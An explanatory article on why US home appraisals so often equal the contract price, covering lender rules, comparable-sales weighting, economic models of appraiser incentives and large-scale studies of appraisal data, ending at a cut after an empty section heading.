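# Home appraisals that match the contract price, and what they show about evaluator capture

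## How a home appraisal works and who supplies the price

A home appraisal is a professional opinion of a house's market value. In the United States, a state-licensed or state-certified appraiser writes it, most often because someone wants to borrow against the house. The house is collateral for the mortgage, so the lender can take it and sell it if the borrower stops paying. The lender therefore wants an outside opinion of its value before making the loan. When the loan is for a purchase, the buyer and seller have already agreed on a contract price, and the appraiser knows it.

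Appraisers very often endorse the contract price. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues found in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation* that 29.4% of appraised values equaled the contract price to the dollar. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1990s. It matters beyond housing because many evaluators depend on people with a stake in the result. Accounting firms audit the companies that pay them. AI developers use AI graders, models that score or approve the output of another model or a person, and may have a strong preference about the score.

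### Who orders the appraisal, and what comes with the order

Lenders want to know a home's value so they can calculate the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by that value. A $240,000 loan on a $300,000 house has a ratio of 80%. If prices fall by a tenth and the borrower defaults, a sale would still cover the debt, ignoring selling costs, but at a ratio of 95% it would not. Earlier research reviewed by Eriksen and colleagues links both the likelihood of default and the size of the lender's loss to this ratio.

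Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set most of the rules for appraisals. They are government-sponsored enterprises that buy mortgages from lenders, which frees the lenders' money for new loans. A lender that hopes to sell them a loan has to follow their appraisal standards. Many lenders also run applications through Fannie Mae's appraisal software even when they don't plan to sell the loan, which is how Fannie Mae came to hold records on millions of appraisals.

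Fannie Mae's *B4-1.1-03, Appraiser Selection Criteria* (2025), part of its Selling Guide for lenders, makes the lender responsible for selecting the appraiser and for the quality of the work. The lender may delegate the selection to an appraisal management company, a firm that assigns jobs to appraisers on lenders' behalf. It may not use an appraisal that the borrower, the seller or a real estate agent ordered, and independence rules dating from 2009 require it to keep its lending staff separate from its appraisal staff. The buyer normally pays for the appraisal, at a median cost of $450 to $700 according to Freddie Mac's *What Homebuyers Can Expect with an Appraisal*. But Fannie Mae's *Understanding Home Appraisals* explains that the lender is the client, and that the appraiser can discuss the result only with the client.

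The appraiser receives the sale contract with the order. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.1-05, Disclosure of Information to Appraisers* (2025) requires the lender to make sure the appraiser has the complete, ratified contract and all its addenda. The appraiser needs the contract because it normally lists any concessions by the seller. A seller who accepts $300,000 but pays $6,000 of the buyer's closing costs has in effect accepted less than $300,000, and an appraiser who did not know about the $6,000 could misread the sale. The contract also states the price, so the appraiser learns that too. If the buyer and seller change the price after the appraisal, the lender does not have to send the appraiser the amended contract or ask for a revised value.

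### From comparable sales to one figure

Nearly all residential appraisers use the sales-comparison method. It has three steps, and each leaves room for judgment.

The appraiser begins by choosing comparable sales, which are recent sales of similar homes. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.3-08, Comparable Sales* (2025) requires at least three closed sales, normally from the past 12 months and where possible from the same market area. Beyond that, the appraiser decides which sales to use. In the data of Eriksen and colleagues, appraisers reported an average of 34 candidate sales per house and used about four.

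Next, the appraiser adjusts the price of each comparable sale for differences from the home being appraised. If a nearby house with a swimming pool sold for $310,000, the house being appraised has no pool, and local buyers pay about $8,000 extra for one, the adjusted price is $302,000. Appraisers make similar adjustments for living area, condition, view, location, seller concessions, and market changes since the sale. Fannie Mae's *B4-1.3-09, Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) sets no cap on the adjustments but requires them to reflect what buyers in that market pay. For example, an appraiser may not use a rule of thumb of $20 per square foot when market analysis supports $100.

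In the last step, reconciliation, the appraiser weights the adjusted prices to reach one figure, which lenders want to the exact dollar. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) point out in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* that adjusted comparable sales almost never agree that closely, so the appraiser has to resolve the differences through the choice of weights. The appraiser's own margin of error may also be wide.

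Take a house with a contract price of $300,000, and suppose that three comparable sales stand at $290,000, $296,000 and $302,000 after adjustment. If *a* stands for the adjusted prices and *w* for the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, the appraised value is

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

Weighting the three sales equally gives $296,000. If the appraiser instead ignores the $290,000 sale and puts one-third of the weight on the $296,000 sale and two-thirds on the $302,000 sale, the result is (296,000 + 2 × 302,000) ÷ 3, or exactly $300,000. Other weights give the same figure, such as one-sixth on the $290,000 sale and five-sixths on the $302,000 sale. All of them put at least two-thirds of the weight on the most expensive comparable.

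Either answer can be defensible. An appraiser has good statistical reasons to give more weight to the most similar house or the nearest one, and the $302,000 house may be both. Fannie Mae's guide requires only that the value fall within the range of the adjusted prices and that the appraiser explain which sales got the most weight and why. Any figure from $290,000 to $302,000 falls within that range. The appraiser may also weight the sales equally, although reviewers commonly believe that Fannie Mae forbids it. The ban on plain averaging in Fannie Mae's *B4-1.3-11, Valuation Analysis and Reconciliation* (2025) applies to a later stage, as the trade publication Appraisal Buzz notes. At that stage, the appraiser compares the result of the sales-comparison method with estimates based on building costs or rental income, if the report includes them.

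These guide topics apply to the older appraisal report format. Since November 2, 2026, lenders have had to submit new reports in a redesigned format unless they obtain an exception. Fannie Mae's *Uniform Appraisal Dataset (UAD) 3.6 Policy* (2025) has separate topics for the new format, with the same titles, on disclosure, comparable sales, adjustments and reconciliation.

### The lower of price and appraisal

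The $4,000 difference between the two answers matters because of how lenders calculate the loan-to-value ratio. Fannie Mae's *B2-1.2-01, Loan-to-Value (LTV) Ratios* (2022) defines the value of a property being purchased as the lower of the sales price and the appraised value. Lenders truncate the ratio to two decimal places, then round it up to the next whole percent. The following calculation uses a $240,000 loan on the example house.

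| Weights on $290,000 / $296,000 / $302,000 | Appraised value | Value the lender uses | Loan-to-value ratio | Ratio after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | $292,000 | $292,000 | 82.19% | 83% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $296,000 | $296,000 | 81.08% | 82% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 80.00% | 80% |
| 0, 0, 1 | $302,000 | $300,000 | 80.00% | 80% |

An appraised value above the contract price doesn't affect the loan, but one even slightly below it can cost the buyer money. This is particularly true for buyers who borrow exactly 80%, because a higher loan-to-value ratio normally requires private mortgage insurance, which the borrower pays for and which protects the lender against default. Under these rounding rules, an appraisal only $38 below the contract price would move the example loan from 80% to 81%.

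If the appraisal comes in at $296,000, the buyer can keep the $240,000 loan, if the lender still offers it, and pay for the insurance. The buyer can also keep the loan at 80% of the appraised value by borrowing $236,800 and finding another $3,200 in cash, or ask the seller to lower the price by $4,000 to match the appraisal. If the buyer thinks the appraisal is inaccurate or poorly supported, they can request a reconsideration of value through the lender. If none of this works, the sale may collapse. An appraisal contingency in the contract lets the buyer cancel in that case. Without one, the buyer may forfeit the earnest money, which is the deposit that accompanies an offer.

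Real estate agents and loan officers also lose when a sale collapses, because agents usually earn their commission only at closing and loan officers commonly earn part of their pay from the loans they close. The lender wants an accurate value because it owns the loan, but it also wants to make loans, and it may sell this one to Fannie Mae within weeks. Eriksen and colleagues describe this as a conflict among the lender, its employees and the investors who eventually hold the debt. For the buyer, a low appraisal can end a purchase they badly want, but it can also warn them against overpaying and give them an argument for a lower price.

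Nearly everyone involved in the deal would like the appraisal to be $300,000 or more. If the value is inflated and the borrower later defaults, much of the harm falls on whoever holds the loan at that point.

### Valuing a house without an appraiser

An automated valuation model is a statistical model that estimates a home's value from sales data, without an appraiser. Fannie Mae runs its own. Such a model isn't subject to pressure from a client, which makes it attractive as a check on appraisers, but it can't account for a fine view or a renovated kitchen that left no trace in the permit records. An appraiser who visits the house can allow for both, so when the two estimates disagree, the appraiser's may be the right one. Eriksen and colleagues also warn in a 2016 paper that researchers' model estimates may themselves be biased.

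Models and stored data already replace some appraisals. Freddie Mac offers certain borrowers an automated evaluation instead of a traditional appraisal. Fannie Mae's version, governed by its *B4-1.4-10, Value Acceptance* (2026), generally depends on finding a prior appraisal of the same property, so it may still rely on an appraiser's earlier opinion.

### Evaluator capture

The contract price in a home purchase is an example of a client's number, the figure or verdict that an evaluator's clients want confirmed. "Client" here means anyone who hires, pays or depends on the evaluator, while in the appraisal trade it means only the lender. Evaluator capture is the drift of evaluators' verdicts toward the client's number through pressure, habit or the selection of evaluators. Selection can cause this drift even if no appraiser changes an opinion, because the average appraisal rises when lenders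 send more work to appraisers whose values tend to be high.

An appraiser can be captured in several ways. The crudest is deliberate inflation. A buyer and seller may collude with a willing appraiser to value a $280,000 house at $300,000 so that the buyer can borrow more against it. An appraiser may also yield to pressure without any collusion. In that case, the appraiser privately thinks $296,000 is the better figure but reports $300,000 to avoid a complaint, an unpaid afternoon answering an appeal, or fewer assignments. A third way is anchoring, a psychological term for the influence of a number already in mind on a later estimate. An appraiser who has read "$300,000" in the contract may sincerely believe that the $302,000 house is the best match among the three comparable sales.

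All of these appraisers could submit the same report on the example house, with the same comparable sales and the same weights. The differences between them matter mainly for choosing a remedy. The threat of losing a license might deter an appraiser who colludes, but it would do little about a bias the appraiser is unaware of. Withholding the contract until the value is final would deal with anchoring, but it would help less when a loan officer telephones with the price.

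An appraisal that matches the contract price does not establish capture in any single case. A price negotiated between an informed buyer and an unrelated seller is evidence of what a house is worth, and an honest appraiser might give it some weight. Rounding also produces some matches, since appraisers mostly report whole thousands and many contract prices are round numbers.

On the example house, an appraiser who ignored the contract and was equally likely to report any whole thousand from $290,000 to $302,000 would hit the contract price of $300,000 one time in thirteen. Real appraisers don't pick values at random, but without capture, their values should still show certain patterns over many houses. Their reasons for favoring one comparable sale over another should lower the value about as often as they raise it, and should not have a larger effect when the plain average falls just short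 of the contract price. An appraiser who treats the contract price as evidence would lower estimates that were above it as well as raise those below it. If the contract price carries little information that the comparable sales lack, a second appraiser who never saw the contract should arrive at about the same value, on average.

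## Why an appraiser might report the contract price: the theory

An appraiser can honestly move an estimate toward the contract price, because the price is evidence of value. The buyer has walked through the house, the seller has lived in it, and both had money at stake when they agreed on the price. But the price also reflects things that would not affect the next sale, such as a buyer's deadline for moving or a seller's impatience.

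Quan and Quigley (1991), in *Price Formation and the Appraisal Function in Real Estate Markets*, turned this into a theory. They treated each sale price as a noisy signal of value and the appraiser's task as extracting the signal. Individual buyers and sellers trade houses only infrequently, while an appraiser observes many sales and can better judge how much of a given price is noise. William Lang and Leonard Nakamura built a similar rule into a 1993 theory of mortgage lending. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, write the rule as

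a = v₀ + γ(V − v₀)

Here v₀ is the contract price, V is the appraiser's estimate before taking the contract into account, and *a* is the best estimate after doing so. All three are in natural logarithms, so small differences between them are roughly percentage differences. The weight γ (gamma) runs from 0, where the appraiser copies the contract price, to 1, where the appraiser ignores it.

The right weight depends on how reliable the two figures are. If their errors are unrelated, γ should equal the variance of the error in the price divided by the sum of the two error variances. An appraiser should give the contract price little weight when valuing one of forty identical townhouses, ten of which sold this spring, and more weight when valuing a lone farmhouse.

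Suppose the two figures are equally reliable, so that γ = 0.5, and the house has a contract price of $300,000. If the comparable sales indicate a value of $282,000, 6% below the price, the best estimate is $291,000, or 3% below. If they indicate $318,000, 6% above the price, the best estimate is $309,000, or 3% above.

This kind of updating moves estimates above and below the contract price toward it in the same way, but only part of the way. An estimate matches the price exactly only if the comparable sales already pointed to that price or the appraiser gives them no weight. Even a mix of careful appraisers and appraisers who copy the contract price would produce about as many low appraisals as high ones, as long as contract prices are not generally too high or too low. In practice, about three in ten appraisals match the contract price, fewer than one in ten fall below it, and the rest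 exceed it.

Rounding doesn't explain how honest estimates could match the contract price so often. Suppose that these estimates follow a bell curve centered on the contract price, with a standard deviation of 3%, and that appraisers round to the nearest $1,000. On the $300,000 house, only about 4% of appraisals would match the price exactly. For 30% to match, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.4%, or $1,300. Only about one appraisal in fifty would then differ from the price by more than 1%, but more than two in five did in the data of Calem and colleagues.

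Cho and Megbolugbe (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of Property Appraisal and Mortgage Redlining*, were the first to test the updating theories against a large set of appraisals. They concluded that weighted averages could not explain the pattern. Their sample contained only completed loans, so it left out low appraisals that had ended a sale. That omission could explain a shortage of low appraisals, but not a spike at the contract price.

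### Weighing the sale against the loan

Calem and colleagues accept that appraisers form their best estimate by updating. Their model concerns what the appraiser then reports. They assume that the appraiser weighs two costs on the lender's behalf. A low appraisal endangers the sale, and with it the lender's fees and future income from the loan. An inflated appraisal hides credit risk. If *r* is the reported value and the best estimate *a* is below the price, the total cost is

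b(v₀ − r) + d(r − a)²

The constant *b* measures how quickly the risk to the sale grows as the reported value falls further below the price, and *d* does the same for the cost of overvaluation. Calem and colleagues square the overvaluation cost because a small exaggeration hardly changes the lender's expected loss, while a large one raises both the chance of default and the amount the lender then loses.

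Imagine the appraiser raising the reported value a little at a time, starting from the best estimate. Each small step saves *b* and adds 2d(r − a), which is zero at first and grows with the exaggeration. The two balance at r = a + b/2d. The appraiser never goes beyond the contract price, because a value above it does nothing more for the sale. This gives three cases:

- If the best estimate is at or above the contract price, the appraiser reports it unchanged.
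- If it is below the price by no more than b/2d, the appraiser reports the contract price.
- If it is further below, the appraiser raises it by b/2d and still reports a low value.

Suppose b = 8 and d = 1, with gaps measured in percentage points, so that b/2d is 4%. If the appraiser's best estimate is 7% below the price, an honest report gives a loss of 8 × 7 = 56, and an exact match gives 7² = 49. Reporting 3% below the price gives 8 × 3 + 4² = 40, the lowest possible loss. If the best estimate is 3% below the price, an honest report gives a loss of 24 and an exact match gives 9, so the appraiser reports the contract price.

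The following table puts the updating and the reporting together for the $300,000 house.

| Estimate from comparable sales | Best estimate after updating (γ = 0.5) | Reported value (b/2d = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| $258,000 (14% below) | $279,000 (7% below) | $291,000 (3% below) |
| $282,000 (6% below) | $291,000 (3% below) | $300,000 (exact match) |
| $318,000 (6% above) | $309,000 (3% above) | $309,000 (3% above) |

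In this model, the appraiser inflates low values without anyone calling or threatening to withhold work. The lender would rather make the loan than lose it over a few percent, but it has to use the lower of the contract price and the appraised value, so it can't ignore a low appraisal. The appraiser solves this problem by not submitting one. Because the first small exaggeration has almost no downside for the appraiser, one who cares at all about saving the sale always exaggerates a low value at least slightly.

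The size of the exaggeration depends on who bears the losses. Calem and colleagues assume that a lender bears the extra risk even when it sells the loan, since the investor would see the low appraisal and demand compensation. But an investor who sees only the inflated value can't demand compensation, so a lender that sells most of its loans may want its appraisers to behave as if *d* were small. That would widen the range of estimates that appraisers report as exact matches.

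### Predictions of the model

The model predicts a spike at the contract price, and its height depends on how widely the best estimates vary. If the estimates form a bell curve centered on the price with a standard deviation of 4%, and b/2d is also 4%, then 34% of appraisals will match the price exactly, 50% will be above it and 16% below it. With a standard deviation of 2%, exact matches rise to 48% and low appraisals drop to 2%. Better appraisers would produce more exact matches, because more of their low estimates would be close enough to the price to be worth raising to it.

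In *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015) used the first version of the model to try to reproduce about 800,000 appraisals from 2007 to early 2012. They assumed that the standard deviation was 2% for half of the best estimates and 10% for the other half. With b/2d set at 8%, the model came close to the real distribution, but it put about 6 percentage points too many appraisals exactly at the contract price. The real data had a similar excess just above the price, perhaps because some appraisers add a few hundred dollars to it. The fit shows that the model can generate the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the model is right, because they used the same data to guide their assumptions.

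Values just below the price should also be scarce, since the appraiser moves most of them up to the price, but the formula still leaves some there. With b/2d at 4%, a best estimate 4.1% below the price becomes a reported value 0.1% below it. If the standard deviation is 2%, there should be about one appraisal less than 1% below the price for every twelve less than 1% above. In the 2013–2015 data of Calem and colleagues, 0.7% of appraisals were less than 1% below the price and 25.6% were less than 1% above, a ratio of about one to 37.

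A small change to the formula would produce a true gap just below the price. Suppose that any shortfall carries a fixed cost *k*, perhaps because it forces the lender to redo the paperwork or reopens the negotiation. An appraiser who would otherwise have reported a value slightly below the price would then report the price itself to avoid *k*. Reports less than √(k/d) below the price would disappear. With d = 1 and k = 4, nobody would report a value less than 2% below the price.

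The most distinctive prediction is about borrowers at a threshold, such as a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, 90% or 95%, above which mortgage insurance or interest costs jump. A borrower at exactly 80% has no room for a low appraisal. A $234,000 loan on the $300,000 house has a ratio of 78%, so the appraised value can fall to $292,500 before the ratio passes 80%. Calem and colleagues call this room a "grace interval". A low appraisal within the interval can still lead the buyer to renegotiate or cancel, but it does less damage to the loan, so the appraiser has less reason to avoid it.

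Their data from 1.3 million loan applications broadly support this. Low appraisals made up 4.8% of appraisals at those three thresholds and 8.8% at ratios away from any threshold. Among appraisals that did not exceed the price, exact matches were about 9 percentage points more common at thresholds, after adjustment for local conditions. However, exact matches as a share of all appraisals barely differed (29.8% against 28.9%), and values above the price were also more common at thresholds. The model by itself predicts that low appraisals would become exact matches, not values above the price.

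Differences between buyers may explain part of the difference in low appraisals. Buyers who have stretched to reach a threshold have less money to bid with, so they may pay less for equivalent houses and give the appraiser less reason to report a value below the contract price. Calem and colleagues found signs of this when they compared contract prices with automated valuations, but judged the effect too small to explain the whole difference.

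In the model, appraisers also exaggerate less when lenders have more reason to fear default, because *d* is then larger. Both versions of the study found fewer exact matches, or more low appraisals, in places with many foreclosures. The evidence on rising markets is less consistent. The 2015 version linked faster price growth to fewer low appraisals, which fits the model, but in the later data exact matches were less common where houses sold quickly and close to the asking price.

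### Information loss

Calem and colleagues call it information loss when an appraiser reports the contract price instead of a lower best estimate. Suppose an appraiser privately values one house at $299,000 and another at $289,000, and both have a contract price of $300,000. If b/2d is 4%, the appraiser will report $300,000 for both. The lender learns that each best estimate was between $288,000 and $300,000, but cannot tell the sound purchase from the one in which the buyer may have overpaid by $11,000.

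A biased appraisal can still be informative. If the model is right and a lender knows that b/2d is 4%, it can correct a report that is 3% below the price by subtracting another 4%. It can take reports above the price at face value. Exact matches are the only reports it can't correct, because the appraiser has added a different, unknown amount to each. Even an honest exact match becomes much less informative, because readers can't distinguish it from the inflated ones.

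This makes a high rate of agreement worse than a steady upward bias of the same average size. A reader could subtract a steady bias, but an evaluator who repeats the client's number whenever it is close to their own estimate removes the distinctions the evaluation was supposed to supply.

Buyers also lose when the appraisal matches the contract price, because they cannot use it to argue for a lower price. Mota (2020), in *When Appraisers Go Low, Contracts Go Lower*, found that a low appraisal sharply raised the chance that the parties would renegotiate the price downward. This held both for buyers whose financing costs the appraisal affected and for buyers who were not financially constrained, who seem to have used the low value as information about the house.

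Mortgage defaults are another sign that exact matches conceal something. The published version of *Appraising home purchase appraisals* (Calem, Kenney and colleagues, 2021) reports that loans with an exact match were more likely to default. The 2018 version put the difference at 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, against an overall default rate of 4.5%. Its loan records from 2003 to 2009 contained the final sale price rather than the original contract price, so some matches may have resulted from renegotiation after a low appraisal.

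### Other explanations for the same spike

Appraisers may confirm the contract price to save effort. Eriksen and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the buyer takes less work than defending another number. Cho and Megbolugbe similarly suggest that appraisers depart from the contract price only when their own estimate is far from it. They add that a low value may require more proof than a high one.

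An appraiser can anchor on the contract price without any motive to match it. An anchored appraiser resembles one who gives the contract too much weight in the updating formula. Anchoring should pull estimates toward the contract price from both above and below, but it would produce a spike at that price only if the contract sometimes completely outweighed the comparable sales.

Of the explanations, competition for work is closest to what people usually mean by pressure on appraisers. The 2018 draft paper *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* models a market in which loan officers first approach a favored group of appraisers who have not recently delivered a low value. They turn to the rest only if the favored ones are busy. In the model, if 100 favored appraisers face 50 jobs a day, each has a 39% chance of getting one. With 100 jobs, the chance is 63%. An appraiser who raises a low value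 to the contract price stays in the favored group but loses some self-esteem. Each appraiser will exaggerate only up to a limit. If matching the contract price would exceed that limit, the appraiser reports the true estimate and drops out of the group.

When work is scarce, losing that place hurts more, so the most an appraiser will add to a valuation rises. In one simulation with 200 appraisers and 50 jobs a day, favored appraisers would add at most about $2,000 to reach the contract price, and the others, who are trying to get back into favor, would add at most $3,800. These amounts depend on speculative inputs, including a value of $5,000 for the appraiser's bad conscience. The prediction held in loans that New Century, a large subprime lender, made between 2003 and 2006. When competition among appraisers was one standard deviation higher, the share of appraisals that exactly matched the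 contract price was 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points higher, depending on how competition was measured.

The explanations lead to different reports in individual cases. The table uses two alternative assumptions. Either appraisers will close a gap of up to 4% between their estimate and the contract price, or anchoring moves their estimate halfway to that price.

| Explanation | Estimate 3% below price | Estimate 7% below price | Estimate 3% above price |
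|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the sale against overvaluation | Exact match | 3% below | 3% above |
| Saved effort | Exact match | 7% below | Exact match |
| Anchoring | 1.5% below | 3.5% below | 1.5% above |
| Competition for work | Exact match | 7% below | 3% above |

Many appraisals come in just above the contract price. Few would if appraisers matched the price only to save effort, because they would then round down to it as well as up. Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017), in *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior*, tested the idea more directly with 3.7 million appraisals and found that appraisers used more comparable sales for exact matches than for values above the price. This is evidence against simple laziness, but appraisers may still match the price to avoid the extra work that only low appraisals bring. An appraiser who reports an exact match may have added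 a fifth comparable sale because the first four did not support the price.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for signs that appraisers match the contract price because it is right. If they do, exact matches should be most common where an automated valuation model gives a value close to the appraiser's. The study found no such relationship.

Their evidence on later business favors the accounts based on incentives. One additional low appraisal in a month reduced the appraiser's later work from the same lender by 3.7%, while exact matches and higher values led to equal amounts of later work. Appraisers who did at least 85% of their work for one lender gave that lender 25.5% more exact matches than other appraisers did, and gave their remaining clients 18.9% fewer. Anchoring does not easily explain this difference, because the appraiser sees the contract price whichever lender places the order.

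A valuation by someone who has not seen the contract would help to separate the explanations, because it estimates what the appraiser would have reported without knowing the price. Researchers could compare this valuation with appraisals that fall below the contract price. If those appraisals exceed it by a constant percentage, the model of Calem and colleagues fits best. Under anchoring, the excess should grow with the gap between the contract price and the valuation. Under the model of competition for work, there should be no excess, because appraisers report truthfully once the gap is too large to hide.

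Comparing appraisals made with and without the contract is less useful for explaining exact matches. Withholding the contract removes both the anchor and the target, so a fall in exact matches could reflect either unconscious or deliberate bias. To tell these apart, researchers need cases in which every appraiser knows the price but the stakes differ, such as loans at 78% and 80% of the home's value, or appraisals for an appraiser's main client and for a minor one.

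### The rule behind the incentive

Calem and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that lenders must use the lower of the contract price and the appraisal. They argue that this rule would distort valuations even if every appraiser were honest. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, and the contract price and the appraisal are each independently equally likely to be $290,000 or $310,000. The lower of the two is $290,000 three times out of four, so the value the lender uses averages only $295,000.

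If the contract price and the appraisal are both unbiased and normally distributed in logarithms, the lower of the two falls short of the true value on average by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between them. If that standard deviation is 5%, the shortfall is 2%, or $6,000 on a $300,000 house. In the 2015 version, Calem and colleagues treat this as a further reason for appraisers to raise low values. But this is a poor way to correct the average shortfall, because it removes the protection of using the lower figure from the loans in which the buyer is most likely to have overpaid.

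They suggest that lenders could calculate the loan-to-value ratio from the contract price and treat the appraisal as separate information about the risk, or that appraisers could report a range of values and let the lender choose a figure within it. Either way, a lender could make the loan it wanted without needing the appraiser to agree with the price.

Calem and colleagues are careful about how far their model supports such changes. They present it as one plausible mechanism among several. The appraiser in the model need not serve only the lender, since *b* could include losses to real estate agents and *d* could include damage to the appraiser's reputation. The model takes the contract price as given, although buyers and sellers may set it with the appraisal in mind. Calem and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule may address problems outside the model. For example, a lender that relied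 on the contract price alone would have less protection against a buyer and seller who inflate that price to get a larger loan.

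## What millions of appraisal records show

Early studies of appraisals relied on loans that had gone through. In Cho and Megbolugbe's data on mortgages from 1993, about 65% of appraised values were above the purchase price, 30% equaled it and 5% were below it, according to a summary by Eriksen and colleagues. Researchers have since obtained records of loan applications, including failed ones, along with the comparable sales that appraisers used. They can now see at which step appraisers reach the contract price, and for whom appraisers raise their valuations the most to reach it.

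### What completed loans leave out

A low appraisal can disappear from loan records in two ways. If the sale falls through, there is no loan to record. If the buyer and seller cut the price to the appraised value, the loan file shows an exact match.

Fout and Yao (2016), in *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract*, studied about 285,000 purchase appraisals in the 20 largest US metropolitan areas from September 2011 to August 2012. They counted an appraisal as low only if it was at least 2% below the contract price. They found that 8.2% of all the appraisals were low, compared with only 3% to 4% of those for completed mortgages.

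After a low appraisal, 51% of buyers and sellers agreed on a lower price, 32% did not complete the sale within 90 days, and 15% went ahead on the original terms. After other appraisals, 8% agreed on a lower price and 25% did not complete the sale within that period.

At these rates, about 82 of every 1,000 appraisals would be low. Roughly 26 of those sales would be missing from the loan records, 42 would appear with a reduced price and 12 with the original price. About 690 of the other 918 sales would also close. If every reduced price equaled the appraised value, the records would contain about 740 loans, with 12 low appraisals (1.6%) and 42 exact matches that had started as low appraisals. The actual share of low appraisals in the records is higher because buyers and sellers often split the difference, which leaves the price above the appraisal. Each additional 1% shortfall in the appraisal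 lowered the final price by about 0.5%.

Calem and colleagues' data show a similar contrast. Among loans completed between 2003 and 2009, 44.8% of appraisals equaled the final sale price. Among applications from 2013 to 2015, 29.5% equaled the contract price. The difference in periods probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because exact matches made up 25% to 30% of applications in every year from 2007 to 2015.

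The most recent large study is *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It used 7.5 million appraisals, again including those that did not lead to a loan.

| Study | Period | Records | Exact matches | Low appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Megbolugbe | 1993 | Completed loans | 30% | 5% |
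| Calem and colleagues | 2003–2009 | Completed loans | 44.8% | 2.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2012–2015 | Appraisals | 31% | 7.5% |
| Calem and colleagues | 2013–2015 | Applications | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Eriksen and colleagues | 2013–2017 | Applications | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Grodzicki and colleagues | 2015–2019 | Appraisals | 28.6% | 8.3% |

The last four rows agree closely, partly because the studies use overlapping records from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The studies therefore do not independently confirm one another.

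Evidence for later years is thinner. National Mortgage Professional's *Hot Housing Market Widens Appraisal Gaps* reported that the share of exact matches rose from 24% to 29% around the time of the pandemic housing boom. Hollier (2023) reported in *FHFA Data Fueling Looks into Appraisal Bias* that low appraisals had become more common in recent years. None of these sources covers 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether appraisers still match the contract price as often.

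### Appraisers against an automated model

Eriksen and colleagues studied 6.5 million appraisals, which they estimate to be about two-thirds of all home purchase appraisals in metropolitan areas from 2013 to 2017. They compared each one with the estimate from Fannie Mae's automated valuation model. The model's estimate was below the contract price for 46.3% of the homes, while the appraiser's was below it for only 7.9%. Appraisers were within 5% of the contract price for 89.1% of homes, compared with 40.9% for the model.

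Some of this difference reflects the model's errors. A rough but unbiased estimate should fall below a fair price about half the time, and an appraiser who has seen the house should make smaller errors. Smaller errors would bring values closer to the price from both sides, but appraisals more than 5% above the price outnumbered those more than 5% below it by about three to one. The model's ratio was only 1.3 to one.

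Despite these differences, the average appraisal was only 0.4% higher than the average model estimate. Model estimates were at least 10% above the contract price for 19.6% of homes, but appraisals were that high for only 2.4%. Appraisals were therefore often below the model's estimate when that estimate was high and above it when it was low, so the differences nearly canceled out.

This makes the average a poor test for bias in appraisals, and a lender that compared only the averages would find almost nothing wrong. Lenders use the lower of price and appraisal, so caution about homes that look like bargains does not offset generosity toward homes that look overpriced.

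### The step at which values reach the price

Eriksen and colleagues also had data on the 25.3 million comparable sales behind these appraisals, including every adjustment the appraisers made, so they could calculate the value each appraiser would have reached by simply averaging the comparable sales. The table shows how often the value was at or above the contract price at each stage. The last two columns split the homes by the automated estimate.

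| Stage | All homes | Model at or above price | Model below price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated estimate | 53.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of the chosen comparable sales | 69.7% | 77.5% | 60.6% |
| Average after adjustments | 74.8% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Final appraised value | 92.1% | 96.8% | 86.6% |

The 16-point rise from the model to the chosen comparable sales is hard to interpret. Appraisers may have picked expensive sales to support the price, or they may have picked sales that reflected a view or a renovation that the model missed. To tell which, researchers would need details of the sales that appraisers rejected, which the records do not provide.

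Adjustments added only about 5 points, and 2 points where the model's estimate was below the contract price. The adjustments entered under "other" look suspicious, however, because appraisers could use that category without specifying a feature. These entries added an average of $65 to a comparable sale across all appraisals, but $901 where the model's estimate was below the contract price. The houses may really have had features worth that much, in which case the model's estimate was too low because it did not account for them.

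Reconciliation, the final weighting, raised the share of homes valued at or above the contract price by another 17 points, or more than 1.1 million homes. Eriksen and colleagues call this an additional 23% of properties, measured relative to the 75% that had already reached the price. When the plain average was below the price, appraisers used unequal weights to raise the value to at least the price in 69% of cases. When the average was at or above the price, they used weights to bring the value below it in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

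Eriksen and colleagues tested whether legitimate reasons for weighting comparable sales unequally could explain this. Three such reasons each made a final value above the plain average 5 to 9 percentage points more likely: the nearest comparable sale was above the average, the sale needing the smallest adjustments was above it, or rounding to the nearest thousand dollars meant rounding up. When the average was below the contract price, a final value above the average was 73 percentage points more likely, even after controlling for all three reasons and the habits of individual appraisers.

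Appraisers' behavior changes abruptly at the contract price. When the plain average was less than 1% above that price, they valued the home above the average in about 26% of cases. When it was less than 1% below, they did so in 94%. It is hard to see why the most similar house would so often be the most expensive one as soon as the average falls below the price. When the average was 4% to 5% below, appraisers still went above it in about 79% of cases, and those who did added about $12,280.

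Some of the results are also consistent with honest use of the contract price. The final value was 1.4% below the plain average when that average was at or above the price, and about 1.1% above the average when it was below the price. Updating and anchoring would both pull values toward the price in this way, but neither readily explains why appraisers raised more than two-thirds of the low averages all the way to the price or beyond.

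Equal weighting is only a benchmark, and the true value of any one house may be higher or lower than the equally weighted average. Comparing appraisals with this average probably understates the total bias, because the average already includes any bias in how appraisers chose and adjusted comparable sales.

### Familiar lenders, loan officers and brokers

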